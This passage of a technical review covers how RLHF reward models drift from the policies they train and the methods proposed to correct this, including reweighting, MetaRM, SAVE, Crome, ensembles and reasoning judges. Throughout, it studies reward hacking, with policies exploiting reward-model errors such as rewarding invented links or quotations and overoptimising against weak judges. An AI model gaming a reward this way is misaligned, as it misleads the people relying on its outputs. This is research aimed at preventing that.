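Other evidence on choosing pairs is less encouraging. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active selection with random selection in online DPO, using policies with at most 7 billion parameters and AI judges for the labels. Active selection did not consistently improve win rate, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did prevent some failures. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness with two of the judges, some runs with random selection collapsed, which lowered average accuracy on general benchmarks by 10 to 12 points. Active selection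 left it almost unchanged.

The two results are compatible because the selection rules are very different. Oh and colleagues chose the prompts on which the policy's responses were most unpredictable, then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. A large difference often means that the model already strongly prefers one response, and the ensemble method would skip such a pair if its members agreed. Oh and colleagues also trained no separate reward model. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proposes another rule, with a theoretical guarantee on the number of labels it needs, so the value of active selection probably depends on the rule. However, no rule can choose a response that the policy never samples. Online methods usually rely on the policy's own randomness to produce new responses, according to *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration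 in RLHF* (2025), which proposes rewarding the policy for exploring uncertain ones.

### Prompts that nobody collected

Labelling new responses to old prompts does not correct for prompt shift. In a long conversation, a policy's earlier replies become part of the prompt, so changing the policy changes the prompts too. Bai and colleagues encountered this problem even with weekly updates. Their reward model predicted much larger gains during reinforcement learning than crowdworkers' choices showed. The predictions came from held-out conversations in which other models had written the earlier replies, whereas the policies being tested wrote every reply in the crowdworkers' conversations. Scoring the crowdworkers' conversations instead removed a significant part of the discrepancy.

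The labelled responses must also include the behaviour the policy should learn. Bai and colleagues collected no new harmlessness comparisons during the weekly updates. In the earlier comparisons, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies and continued the conversation with the more harmful of two replies. The data therefore contained few examples of a thoughtful answer to a harmful request. Some early policies learned to give the same exaggerated response to any sensitive question, such as recommending therapy whenever users expressed slight displeasure. More labels collected in the same way would probably not have taught them a better answer.

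Annotators who write their own prompts, as Meta's did, can adapt them to cover new behaviour as the policy changes. They still won't anticipate everything users ask, so a developer has to keep sampling real use to find what they missed.

### Cost and delay

Meta did not publish what its labels cost. Interconnects' *Llama 2*, an outside commentary, estimates that the preference data cost about $25 million at market rates, or roughly $18 per comparison. Lambert notes that many new teams use AI feedback or existing reward models instead of human preference data.

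Delay is a separate problem, and frequent updates make it worse. The online procedures of Asghari and colleagues wait for labels after every 64 choices, so 20,000 choices take more than 300 rounds. A simulator provides labels immediately, but if human labellers took an hour per batch, 20,000 choices would take 13 days of continuous labelling, and 200,000 would take about 130. Larger batches allow more people to work in parallel, but the policy then moves further between updates. Developers can partly compensate for this shift by reweighting old labels towards the current policy's responses.

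AI labellers remove most of the delay, but the quality of fresh labels still depends on the labeller. In experiments by Oh and colleagues, some policies trained with a weak AI judge reached win rates above 90% according to that judge, while their accuracy on general benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. These policies overoptimised even though every label was for a current response, because the judge's errors never changed.

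### Responses that people find hard to compare

As a policy improves, its responses become more alike in quality, so each comparison carries less information. This is probably why the accuracy of Bai and colleagues' reward model fell from 74% on the first-stage pairs to 67% on the last. In Meta's later batches, the share of pairs that annotators rated as nearly equal rose sharply. Its final helpfulness reward model ranked 80.7% of pairs correctly when annotators found one response significantly better, but only 54.7% when they saw a negligible difference or were unsure.

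Near-ties need many more labels than clear preferences. If 90% of people prefer one response, about 6 independent labels are typically enough to distinguish their preference from an even split with 95% confidence, but if 55% prefer it, that takes nearly 400. A reward model can combine evidence from many pairs, so it doesn't need that many labels for each one, but each label on a near-tie still provides much less information. Meta considers accuracy on clearly different pairs most important for improving the policy, but those pairs become rarer with each round.

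Errors that labellers cannot see are more serious than near-ties, because extra labels strengthen the wrong preference. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers to reward honesty but did not expect them to check many facts, and the workers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. Training on such choices rewards a policy for inventing links, and labelling its new responses would reinforce that behaviour. The crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's own researchers on only about 63% of comparisons.

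Labellers with better tools can catch some of these errors, as Skywork's annotators did with search engines and language models. Asghari and colleagues suggest having a person check an AI-written argument for why one response is better. That could make a long proof or a large program easier to judge, but they haven't tested it, and a persuasive argument for the wrong response could mislead the checker.

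## Can a reward model be corrected without new human labels?

New labels cost money and take time, so researchers have looked for ways to make better use of the pairs they already have. Some refit the reward model to the current policy's responses. Others try to make it less dependent on accidental cues such as length, or combine several reward models and trust a score less where the models disagree.

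### Reweighting old pairs towards the current policy

Importance weighting is a standard statistical correction for data that come from a different distribution than the one of interest. Ackermann and colleagues apply it to preference pairs. A pair counts for more if the current policy has become more likely to write its two responses, and for less if it has nearly stopped writing them. If the starting policy π₁ wrote both responses and πₜ is the current policy, the pair's weight is

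w = [πₜ(y₁ | x) / π₁(y₁ | x)] × [πₜ(y₂ | x) / π₁(y₂ | x)].

Training multiplies each pair's Bradley–Terry loss by w. The labels need no correction, because people's choice between two texts doesn't depend on which policy wrote them. With unlimited pairs, the weighted loss equals the ordinary loss on the current policy's responses, so the fit converges to the best reward model for that policy. Ordinary training on the old pairs may not converge to that model.

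In an earlier example, the reward model could only add or subtract a fixed amount per 100 words. Only 1% of its training pairs compared 400 words with 500, but the later policy produced only responses of those lengths. Importance weighting would give those pairs a weight of about 100 and the rest almost none, which would move the estimate from +1.46 to the correct −1.5. However, a dataset of 10,000 pairs would contain only 100 useful ones.

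For real text the weights are far more extreme. If the current policy gives a response 0.1 nats more log-probability per token than the starting policy did, the difference over 100 tokens is 10 nats, and the ratio for that response is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the other response in the pair has the same ratio, the pair's weight is the product of the two, about 485 million. The weights average 1 over the starting policy's pairs, so if a few are enormous, nearly all the others must be close to zero, and the reward model in effect learns from a handful of pairs. In Ackermann and colleagues' error bound, the number of pairs needed for a given guarantee grows with the square of the largest weight.

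They therefore flatten the weights by raising each one to a small power, 0.001 in all their language model experiments. That turns a weight of 22,000 into 1.01 and a weight of 485 million into 1.02.

The full procedure alternates between training the policy on 100,000 of its own responses and retraining the reward model on the old pairs with new weights. At each switch, the KL penalty's reference point also moves to the latest policy. The table shows how often a gold model preferred the policy's response to a reference response, with three rounds.

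| Task and policy | Before | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The gains were large for summaries and about 3 points for chat. For Pythia 1B, the procedure took 19% longer than ordinary training. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge, the procedure still raised the win rate on summaries from 57.0% to 70.4%.

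It is less clear that the weights caused the improvement. After flattening, the weights of two pairs differ by only about 10% even if their log weights originally differed by 100 nats. In the word-count example, even if the later policy were a million times less likely than the starting policy to write each short answer, the flattened weights would raise the long pairs' share of the loss only from 1% to 1.03%. In the single runs with Pythia 1B described earlier, moving the KL reference point alone gave a win rate of 67.5%. Adding the weights raised it to 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three, so the new reference point accounts for 8 of the full procedure's 12-point gain over ordinary training. The remaining 4 points may be partly noise, since the win rate moved between 70% and 74% with no clear trend when Ackermann and colleagues varied the flattening power from 0.001 to 0.03.

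The method also requires the starting policy's probability for every response in the dataset. A developer who collected the pairs from a single known policy has these probabilities, but public datasets mix responses from many models, some of them closed. The weights correct only for response shift, since the formula assumes the prompts stay the same.

### Learning from the policy's unlabelled responses

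The current policy's responses contain some information even without labels, and one approach is to use them to guess the labels. Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented an earlier method that samples 10 responses to a prompt, groups those with the same meaning, and treats a response from the largest group as preferred. The resulting policies did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning in three of four comparisons.

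Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, use the unlabelled responses without guessing which is better. They sampled two responses to each of 1,000 prompts and measured the difference between the two scores. As the policy trained, these differences shrank, and by the end most of them were close to zero. Their method, MetaRM, tries to restore the differences. For k responses s₁ to sₖ from the current policy, it measures the spread of the scores as

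J = (2/k²) × the sum of σ(|r(x, sᵢ) − r(x, sⱼ)|) over all pairs of responses.

Each update then has four steps:

1. Compute J on a batch of the current policy's responses, with five per prompt.
2. Make a temporary copy of the reward model and adjust its weights to increase J.
3. Compute the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss of this copy on old labelled pairs.
4. Use the gradient of that loss to update the original reward model.

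Dou and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, MetaRM gives old pairs more weight when learning from them also helps the reward model separate the new responses. They tested MetaRM with Llama-2 7B on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and on summaries, training the reward model and then the policy over several rounds. People compared the policy's responses with those of the starting policy on 100 prompts per task.

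| Round | Harmlessness, wins | Helpfulness, wins | Summaries, wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 44% | 54% |
| 2 | 63% | 65% | 57% |
| 3 | 72% | 69% | 63% |
| 4 | 68% | 65% | 77% |
| 5 | not reported | not reported | 69% |

The policy from MetaRM's best round won 54% to 67% of human comparisons against a policy trained with an ordinary reward model, and lost 5% to 27%. There are no round-by-round results for the ordinary reward model, so extra training may explain part of the advantage. MetaRM also helped under prompt shift, when the unlabelled responses came from prompts in other datasets. In that setting, with GPT-4 as the judge, it won about 40% of comparisons against ordinary training and lost 18% to 26%.

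MetaRM's weakness is that J increases with the spread of scores, whether or not the scores are correct. Swapping the scores of two responses leaves J unchanged, and doubling every score raises it without adding information. Small score differences may even be accurate, because trained policies write more uniform responses. Dou and colleagues found that accuracy on held-out original pairs barely changed, but they did not measure accuracy on the new policy's responses, which the method is meant to improve. The decline after the third or fourth round suggests that the old pairs can guide the reward model correctly for only a few rounds.

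Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, train the reward model using its own scores. Their method, SAVE, adds a second output to the reward model, which predicts the average score that the policy's responses to a prompt will get. Suppose the prediction is 2.0 and three responses score 3.1, 2.1 and 0.7. SAVE treats the first as good and the last as bad, and early in training it discards the middle one because its score is too close to the prediction. An update then pushes the good response's score further above the predicted average and the bad one's further below. As training proceeds, SAVE gradually includes responses with scores closer to the prediction.

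Wang and colleagues started from a Skywork-Reward-V2 model with 3 billion parameters and averaged its accuracy over six benchmarks.

| Further training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 76.0% |
| Labelled pairs from UltraFeedback | 76.4% |
| Highest- against lowest-scoring response from the policy | 76.1% |
| SAVE, with the average of the sampled scores in place of the prediction | 68.6% |
| SAVE, with the policy frozen | 76.5% |
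| SAVE | 77.3% |

A gain of 1.3 points without new labels is respectable for a reward model already trained on 26 million curated pairs. But SAVE is fragile. Accuracy collapsed when the researchers replaced the predicted average with the actual one, even though the prediction is trained to match it. Accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes, the benchmark closest to ordinary human preference, rose only from 68.4% to 68.6%, and it fell to 67.5% when a weaker policy supplied the responses.

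The improved reward model trained better policies. A new policy trained against it won 33.9% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, while one trained against the original reward model won 30.2% and the starting policy won 31.9%. A policy trained with the method in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), which feeds the policy's internal states to the reward model so that it can track changes in the policy, won 32.6%. A language model judged all these comparisons.

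Wang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning naturally finds the responses that a reward model misjudges, and that these responses are ideal training material. They prove this under certain assumptions, including that errors grow during training. However, finding a misjudged response helps only if there is some evidence of its true quality, and SAVE has only the reward model's own score. If the reward model overrates invented quotations, responses that contain them will score above average, and SAVE will raise their scores further.

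### Protecting what the language model already knew

A reward model starts as a language model whose internal states encode a great deal about text. The new output layer starts with random weights, and training it can distort those states. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, limit this damage by keeping the original text-predicting layer next to the new one. Both layers read the same internal states, and training minimises

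(1 − α) × (Bradley–Terry loss) + α × (text-prediction loss).

The simplest and most reliable version uses a text-prediction loss that falls as the model gives more probability to the preferred responses. It needs only one reward model and no extra data. Yang and colleagues tested it with Gemma-2B on pairs similar to the training data and on two datasets with different prompts and responses. They also tested an ensemble of three ordinary reward models.

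| Reward model | Training pairs | Familiar data | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40,000 | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| Ensemble of three | 40,000 | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
| With text prediction | 40,000 | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| Ordinary | 400,000 | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| Ensemble of three | 400,000 | 72.8% | 76.8% | 73.7% |
| With text prediction | 400,000 | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

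On both unfamiliar datasets, adding the loss helped more than using ten times as many pairs. The same was true on RewardBench, where a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 78.3% when trained with the loss on 40,000 pairs and 76.3% when trained without it on 400,000. Freezing the internal states altogether worked poorly, reaching only 64% accuracy on familiar data.

The method also delayed overoptimisation. With best-of-N sampling up to 405 responses, the gold reward rose by about 1.5 with Yang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter reward model and by about 0.5 with an ordinary one. In reinforcement learning, the gold reward started to fall early with ordinary reward models but kept rising with theirs, and it held up when they reversed a quarter of the training labels.

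These experiments used small models, and the benefit may shrink as reward models improve. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a larger dataset, the RewardBench score rose 2.3 points, from 84.7% to 87.0%. The gold model also came from the same dataset as the training prompts, so the policy experiments involved little prompt shift.

### Training across several domains

If a cue such as length goes with quality in one domain but not in another, training on both can reveal that the cue is unreliable. *Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning* (Jia, 2024) builds this into training. For one domain at a time, an inner loop trains a policy to imitate example responses, weighting each by exp(r/β), where r is its reward. An outer loop then adjusts the reward model so that the resulting policy gives more probability to the preferred response in each of the domain's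 labelled pairs. Since all domains share one reward model, it has to provide a useful training signal in each of them.

Jia tested the method with Flan-T5 XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, on 22 held-out domains. Four were categories of Amazon reviews, and 18 were Reddit communities in the SHP dataset. In the Reddit experiment, GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with those Reddit users had preferred. The averages over the 18 communities were as follows.

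| Policy training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Imitation of example answers | 55% |
| Reinforcement learning on the training domains | 57% |
| Reinforcement learning on the held-out domain, with an ordinary reward model | 60% |
| Jia's method | 67% |

Jia's method needs no preference labels from the new domain, but it does need example answers. A developer who has good legal answers but no comparisons between them could use it, but it doesn't help with prompts nobody anticipated. Each update of the reward model also takes a lot of compute, because the method has to trace the update's effect through 50 to 200 steps of policy training. Jia's convergence proof assumes that the policy's loss is strongly convex, which isn't true of neural networks.

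### Creating the missing comparisons

Developers can also construct pairs that separate quality from accidental cues. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, do this with a language model in a method called Crome:

1. The language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy or relevance.
2. It rewrites an existing answer to make one of these qualities better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The direction of the change supplies the label.
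3. The researchers also place pairs of answers under an unrelated question and label them as ties. Neither answer is any use there, so the reward model learns to ignore whatever else differs between them.
4. They keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and train on these together with the original data.

A tie has a target probability of 50%, so its loss is lowest when the two scores are equal. Nobody has to list the accidental cues in advance, an advantage over methods that specifically target length or formatting.

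Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4 points, with gains of up to 13.2 points on safety and 7.2 on reasoning. It also made reward models more robust to the edits in reWordBench. Best-of-N results improved across the values of N that Srivastava and colleagues tried, including large ones, where rare cues are more likely to mislead the reward model.

The quality of the new labels depends on the language model that produced them. If it inserts a supposed error that is actually correct, or fails to list a quality that people care about, the reward model learns incorrect preferences. The rewriting model also has its own style, which could become a new accidental cue. Crome reduces this risk by making answers both better and worse, so that rewritten text appears among both the preferred and the rejected answers. Deciding which features are accidental is harder. Srivastava and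 colleagues assume that true quality depends only on the listed qualities, but some people prefer short or bulleted answers, and the tied pairs teach the reward model to disregard such features.

### Ensembles of reward models

A developer can leave a reward model as it is and try to identify the scores that deserve less trust. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes ensembles as the predominant way to do this. In the simplest version, the developer trains several reward models on the same pairs, changing only the random seed, and uses the variance of their scores as a measure of uncertainty.

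*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) popularised the approach. A policy can train on the mean of the scores, on the lowest score, or on the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose three reward models give one response 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and all three give a second response 0.5. The mean favours the first response (0.6 against 0.5), while the minimum favours the second (0.5 against 0.1). Taking the minimum is a practical version of the cautious policy described earlier, which judges each option by its lowest plausible reward. The models' scores must be on a common scale for this to work. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so a model that scored everything 5 points lower than the others would always supply the minimum.

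Yang and colleagues found that ensembles, especially those using the minimum rule, withstood optimisation better than one ordinary reward model but less well than their own single model trained with text prediction.

How much an ensemble helps depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from a standard formula. If each of J members has errors with variance s², and the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ, the mean score has an error variance of

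v = s² × [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J].

As J grows, v approaches ρs² rather than zero. With a correlation of 0.5, 100 members reduce v only about as much as two independent ones would. Afrin and Shihab then show that if the errors are normally distributed with mean zero, the score of the response selected by best-of-N overstates its quality by at most √(2v log N) on average. The table shows this limit for N = 1,000 and s = 1.

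| Members | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 2.6 |

When the errors of an ensemble's members are correlated, nearly all of the benefit comes from the first few members, so making the members differ helps more than adding more of them. Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues found that ensembles whose members came from separate pretraining runs generalised better than those whose members differed only in the seed for reward model training, and both did better than single reward models. A likely reason is that separately pretrained networks encode features such as length on different scales, so they distribute weight differently among correlated features.

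Even the more varied ensembles did not eliminate overoptimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues found that several kinds of exploitation persisted because every member made similar errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* reaches the same conclusion mathematically. As an ensemble grows, the trained policy converges to the policy that suits the members' average reward, including any bias they share.

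Disagreement between ensemble members cannot reveal an error they all share. If every member overrates invented quotations by 0.9, their scores match and any penalty for disagreement is zero. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the members' scores can detect such an error, because the scores would be the same if invented quotations really were that good.

Detecting an error that all members of an ensemble share requires an outside measure of quality. This measure doesn't have to come from a person; a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, for example. But a single noisy check isn't enough, because its own errors look exactly like shared errors. Afrin and Shihab show that two checks with independent errors solve this problem. In tests on real models, using ensembles drawn from five models in three families, they also found that disagreement between members is a limited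 warning sign when the search for high scores intensifies. They cite Gleave and Irving (2022), who found that an ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual error.

Running several reward models also takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that need less, including a shared network with several output layers and ensembles of LoRA adapters, which are small trainable add-ons. The adapters proved more effective against overoptimisation than separate output layers. *WARM* (Ramé and colleagues, 2024) averages the weights of several reward models into one network, which takes no more compute to run than an ordinary reward model. According to *UMM-RM*, this improves reliability on unfamiliar data. But averaging normally works only for networks that start from the same pretrained model, so it gives up the variety that Eisenstein and colleagues found most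 useful. The averaged network also returns only one score, so there is no disagreement between models to measure.

### When the pairs contain no relevant evidence

The differences between these methods are clearest in the earlier length example. Every training pair compared a long, correct response with a short, wrong one, so the data determined only that the weights on length and correctness sum to 2. Suppose the policy now writes long, wrong answers, and the reward model must compare them with short, correct ones.

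Importance weighting cannot help, because the reward model's weights for length and correctness still add up to 2 however much each training pair counts. MetaRM would increase the score difference between the new responses, but this could favour either response. Weights of −3 for length and 5 for correctness put the short, correct answer 8 points ahead, while weights of 5 and −3 put the long, wrong one 8 points ahead. Both sets of weights fit every training pair and give the same J. SAVE would strengthen whichever ranking the reward model already had.

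Yang and colleagues' text-prediction loss may change how the model divides weight between length and correctness, but the result depends on whether the language model encoded correctness more strongly than length. Jia's method can find the right division if length and correctness don't always go together in at least one training domain. If they always go together in every domain, the training data is as ambiguous for Jia's method as it is for ordinary training.

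Crome can resolve the ambiguity by adding the missing evidence. It rewrites a long, correct answer to make it wrong, which gives a pair that differs only in correctness. It also places a pair of answers under an unrelated question and labels them as tied, which pushes the weight on length towards zero. This evidence comes from the language model, so Crome works only if that model can tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

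An ensemble may reveal the ambiguity but cannot resolve it. Three members with weights of (0, 2), (1, 1) and (1.5, 0.5) would agree on every training pair, but they would score the long, wrong answer 0, 1 and 1.5, and the short, correct one 2, 1 and 0.5. A developer can use that disagreement to decide which comparison to pay people to label. If all three members had learned weights of (1.5, 0.5), they would all prefer the wrong answer, and their scores would give the developer no reason to have the comparison labeled.

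## Do judges that reason before deciding generalise better?

In the length example, a language model that worked through the question before judging might find the mistake in a long, wrong answer. Reward models that do this often beat scalar models on unfamiliar questions with right and wrong answers. The advantage is much less clear when preferences depend on style, and these judges also do worse on responses from stronger policies.

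### From scores to written verdicts

A generative reward model keeps the layer that predicts text. Its input is usually an instruction, a prompt and two responses, and its output is a verdict such as "A" or "B". The simplest version is an ordinary chat model with a suitable instruction and no extra training.

Developers can also fine-tune the model on preference pairs. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, did this without any written reasoning. Their model learns to give a high probability to the letter of the preferred response, and that probability serves as the reward. Language models tend to favour a response because of its position, so GRAM compares each response y with a reference response in both orders:

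r(x, y) = ½ × [P("A" when y comes first) + P("B" when y comes second)].

If the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6, the reward is 0.75.

A reasoning judge, which writes an explanation before its verdict, can learn by imitation. A stronger language model writes explanations for labelled pairs, and the judge learns from those that end in the right verdict. With DPO, explanations that end in the wrong verdict are the rejected examples.

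The other way is reinforcement learning, as in *RM-R1* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *J1* (Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025). In its basic form, the judge writes several explanations for the same pair, each with a verdict, and gets a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise, so nobody has to label the reasoning. If six of eight verdicts match, the average reward is 0.75. The six explanations with matching verdicts become more likely because their reward is 0.25 above average, and the other two become less likely because theirs is 0.75 below.

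Reasoning could help because a scalar model must score a text in a single pass, while a reasoning judge can work in steps and use each written step in the next. It can solve the problem, recalculate a total or trace a program line by line. Much of that skill comes from the language model's earlier training, so it doesn't depend on the preference pairs.

But a judge trained on the same labels as a scalar model gets no more help from them in separating length from correctness. In the length example, "the first answer is correct" and "the first answer is more thorough" lead to the right verdict on every training pair, so both earn a reward of 1. A judge has an advantage only if it already tends to check answers and training doesn't weaken that tendency.

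### Generative models can generalise better without reasoning

Wang and colleagues trained scalar and generative models on the same 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a public collection. They tested the models on unseen pairs from that collection and on two unfamiliar benchmarks. The table shows accuracy for models built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Reward model | Familiar: Unified-Feedback | Unfamiliar: RewardBench | Unfamiliar: HHH-Alignment |
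|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 69.3% | 74.1% | 76.0% |
| Scalar, with text-prediction loss | 72.7% | 77.4% | 79.7% |
| Generative | 66.8% | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| GRAM | 70.4% | 85.1% | 85.4% |

The plain generative model was 2.5 points worse than the scalar model on familiar pairs but 4 to 6 points better on unfamiliar ones. None of these models wrote out any reasoning, so reasoning can't explain the difference. One possible cause is that a generative model keeps its text-predicting layer, which may protect what the language model had already learned. The second row supports this, since adding a text-prediction loss to the scalar model produced more than half of the gain on unfamiliar pairs. Another possible cause is that the generative model reads both responses together, while the scalar model scores them separately.

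GRAM itself adds two steps. Before using any labels, it learns to write both responses to each prompt, which gives it practice with varied answers to the same question. It then trains towards a probability of 90% for the preferred response instead of 100%, a technique called label smoothing. If d is the difference between the model's raw scores for "A" and "B", and A is the preferred response, the loss becomes

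−log σ(d) + 0.1 × d.

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, and the second penalises large differences. The total is lowest at d = log 9, or about 2.2, so the model can't keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident about easy pairs. Label smoothing alone raised the plain generative model's RewardBench accuracy by only 0.7 points. Most of GRAM's gain must therefore come from the response-writing stage or from combining that stage with label smoothing.

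### Scalar, reasoning and hybrid models on the same data

Wang and colleagues cite *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan and colleagues, 2024) as early evidence that written reasoning can improve a generative reward model's accuracy. A more recent paper, *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026), directly compares all the main designs: a scalar model, a reasoning judge and two hybrids. All four started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and were trained on the same 43,201 examples, which covered general chat, mathematics, science, code and safety.

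In a hybrid, one copy of the language model writes an evaluation of the responses. A second copy, with a scalar output, reads the prompt, the responses and the evaluation, and then scores each response. The simpler hybrid trains its writer to rank the responses correctly in its own text. The other, LatentRM, trains the writer to produce whatever evaluation most helps the scalar part. For an evaluation z of input x, the writer's reward is

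log P(label | x, z),

where P is the probability that the scalar part gives to the ranking in the label. Suppose that after reading one evaluation the scalar part gives the preferred response an 80% chance, and after reading another it gives 50%. The rewards are −0.22 and −0.69, so the first evaluation becomes more likely and the second less likely. A reward for right verdicts would treat two correct evaluations alike, but this one favours whichever makes the scalar part more confident in the right answer.

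The table gives results on familiar data as a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and −1 for a reversed one. With two responses and no ties, an average correlation of 0.6 corresponds to 80% accuracy. The correctness test uses pairs of right and wrong responses from Frick and colleagues, with both responses in a pair coming from the same model.

| Reward model | Familiar data, rank correlation | Unfamiliar: RM-Bench | Unfamiliar: correctness test |
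|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 0.67 | 75.7% | 65.8% |
| Reasoning judge, untrained | 0.50 | 77.8% | 67.2% |
| Reasoning judge, reinforcement learning | 0.59 | 81.3% | 64.0% |
| Simpler hybrid | 0.71 | 81.7% | 71.9% |
| LatentRM | 0.71 | 82.8% | 72.1% |

The scalar model easily beat both judges on familiar data, but on unfamiliar data it lost even to the untrained judge, which had used no preference labels. The scalar model evidently learned a lot from the labels about the familiar datasets and much less that carried over to other questions.

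Reinforcement learning helped the judge on familiar data and on RM-Bench but lowered its accuracy in all five parts of the correctness test. The trained judge beat the scalar model by 9.5 points on mathematics problems, but it was 11.8 points worse on following instructions and 9.5 points worse on code, where its accuracy was exactly 50%. Part of the problem may be that the judge writes marks out of 10 with one decimal place, so it can easily give two responses the same mark, whereas scalar outputs almost never tie.

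Reasoning also reduced the influence of style. On RM-Bench, the scalar model was right 86.7% of the time when the better response had the more elaborate style, but only 61.6% when the worse response did. LatentRM was right 83.5% and 81.3% of the time in the same two cases.

The hybrids did best overall, and the simpler one came close to LatentRM. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from giving the scalar output access to the reasoning, and less from how the model that writes it learned to reason. However, Lee and colleagues ran each version only once. The scalar model also scored each response alone, while the other models were given all the candidates together, so this experiment, like GRAM's, doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

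Other reasoning judges also do well on RM-Bench, but their results depend heavily on the language model they start from. In the figures that Lee and colleagues collected, J1 scored 73.4% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 82.7% with a 70-billion-parameter one, using the same general method. On the correctness test, the smaller version scored 52.8%, barely better than guessing, while the larger one scored 70.2%.

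### When the difference is a matter of style

Mathematics and factual questions suit a judge that can check its answer, but *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether a reward model can tell which style a user wants. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differed in formality, length, technicality and similar features, then wrote a prompt for each response that made it the best choice. For example, a short, formal definition of armed robbery suits a request for wording to use in a legal document, while a casual explanation suits a request for a talk to teenagers. Each prompt also has two paraphrases.

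Zhou and Li tested 24 combinations of model and scoring method. Pairwise accuracy counts ties as errors. Best-of-four accuracy is the share of prompts for which the right response ranked first. Consistency is the share of prompts for which all three phrasings gave the same complete ranking.

| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-four accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scalar | 69.97% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
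| Qwen3-235B, ranks all four responses | 69.77% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranks all four responses | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, probability of "YES" | 66.8% | 43.8% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, marks each response out of 10 | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |

The scalar model led on pairwise accuracy by only 0.2 points, and the best generative model matched it at picking the best of four responses. The scalar model's main advantage was consistency, which it achieved with 8 billion parameters against 235 billion. Some of the generative models' inconsistency may come from response order, which Zhou and Li shuffled before asking for a ranking.

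These results provide little evidence about reasoning judges, because the generative models were not trained as judges and were told to give only a verdict. The scoring method also had a large effect. Qwen3-235B lost nearly 12 points when it gave whole-number marks instead of a ranking, and Llama-3.1-8B fell to 30% with such marks. An accuracy that far below 50% is almost certainly due to ties. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model avoided ties by using the probability of "YES" as its score, and its accuracy was almost 9 points higher than Qwen3-235B's with whole-number marks.

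### Do reasoning judges go out of date?

A reasoning judge trained on responses from one generation of models will also have to judge responses from the next. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests how judges handle this shift, using difficult mathematics problems. It divides language models into a weaker group, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems on a single try, and a stronger, mostly newer group, which solved 42% to 50%. Each pair contained a correct and an incorrect solution by the same model, so a judge couldn't succeed by recognising the better model's style.

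GPT-4o wrote the training explanations. Three language models learned from about 70,000 examples by imitation, DPO or both, which gave nine judges for each group of responses. A verdict counted as correct only if the judge chose the correct solution in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

Two of their measures matter most here. Let J_weak be a judge trained on the weaker models' responses and J_strong one trained on the stronger models' responses. Then

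FutureProof = accuracy of J_weak on strong responses − accuracy of J_weak on weak responses

RefreshAdvantage = accuracy of J_strong on strong responses − accuracy of J_weak on strong responses.

The table shows raw accuracies for judges trained with both imitation and DPO, taken from the first version of *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges* (2025).

| Judge | Trained on weak, tested on weak | Trained on weak, tested on strong | Trained on strong, tested on strong |
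|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.5% | 55.3% | 59.3% |
| Ministral-8B | 56.7% | 53.3% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-24B | 71.4% | 65.2% | 71.1% |

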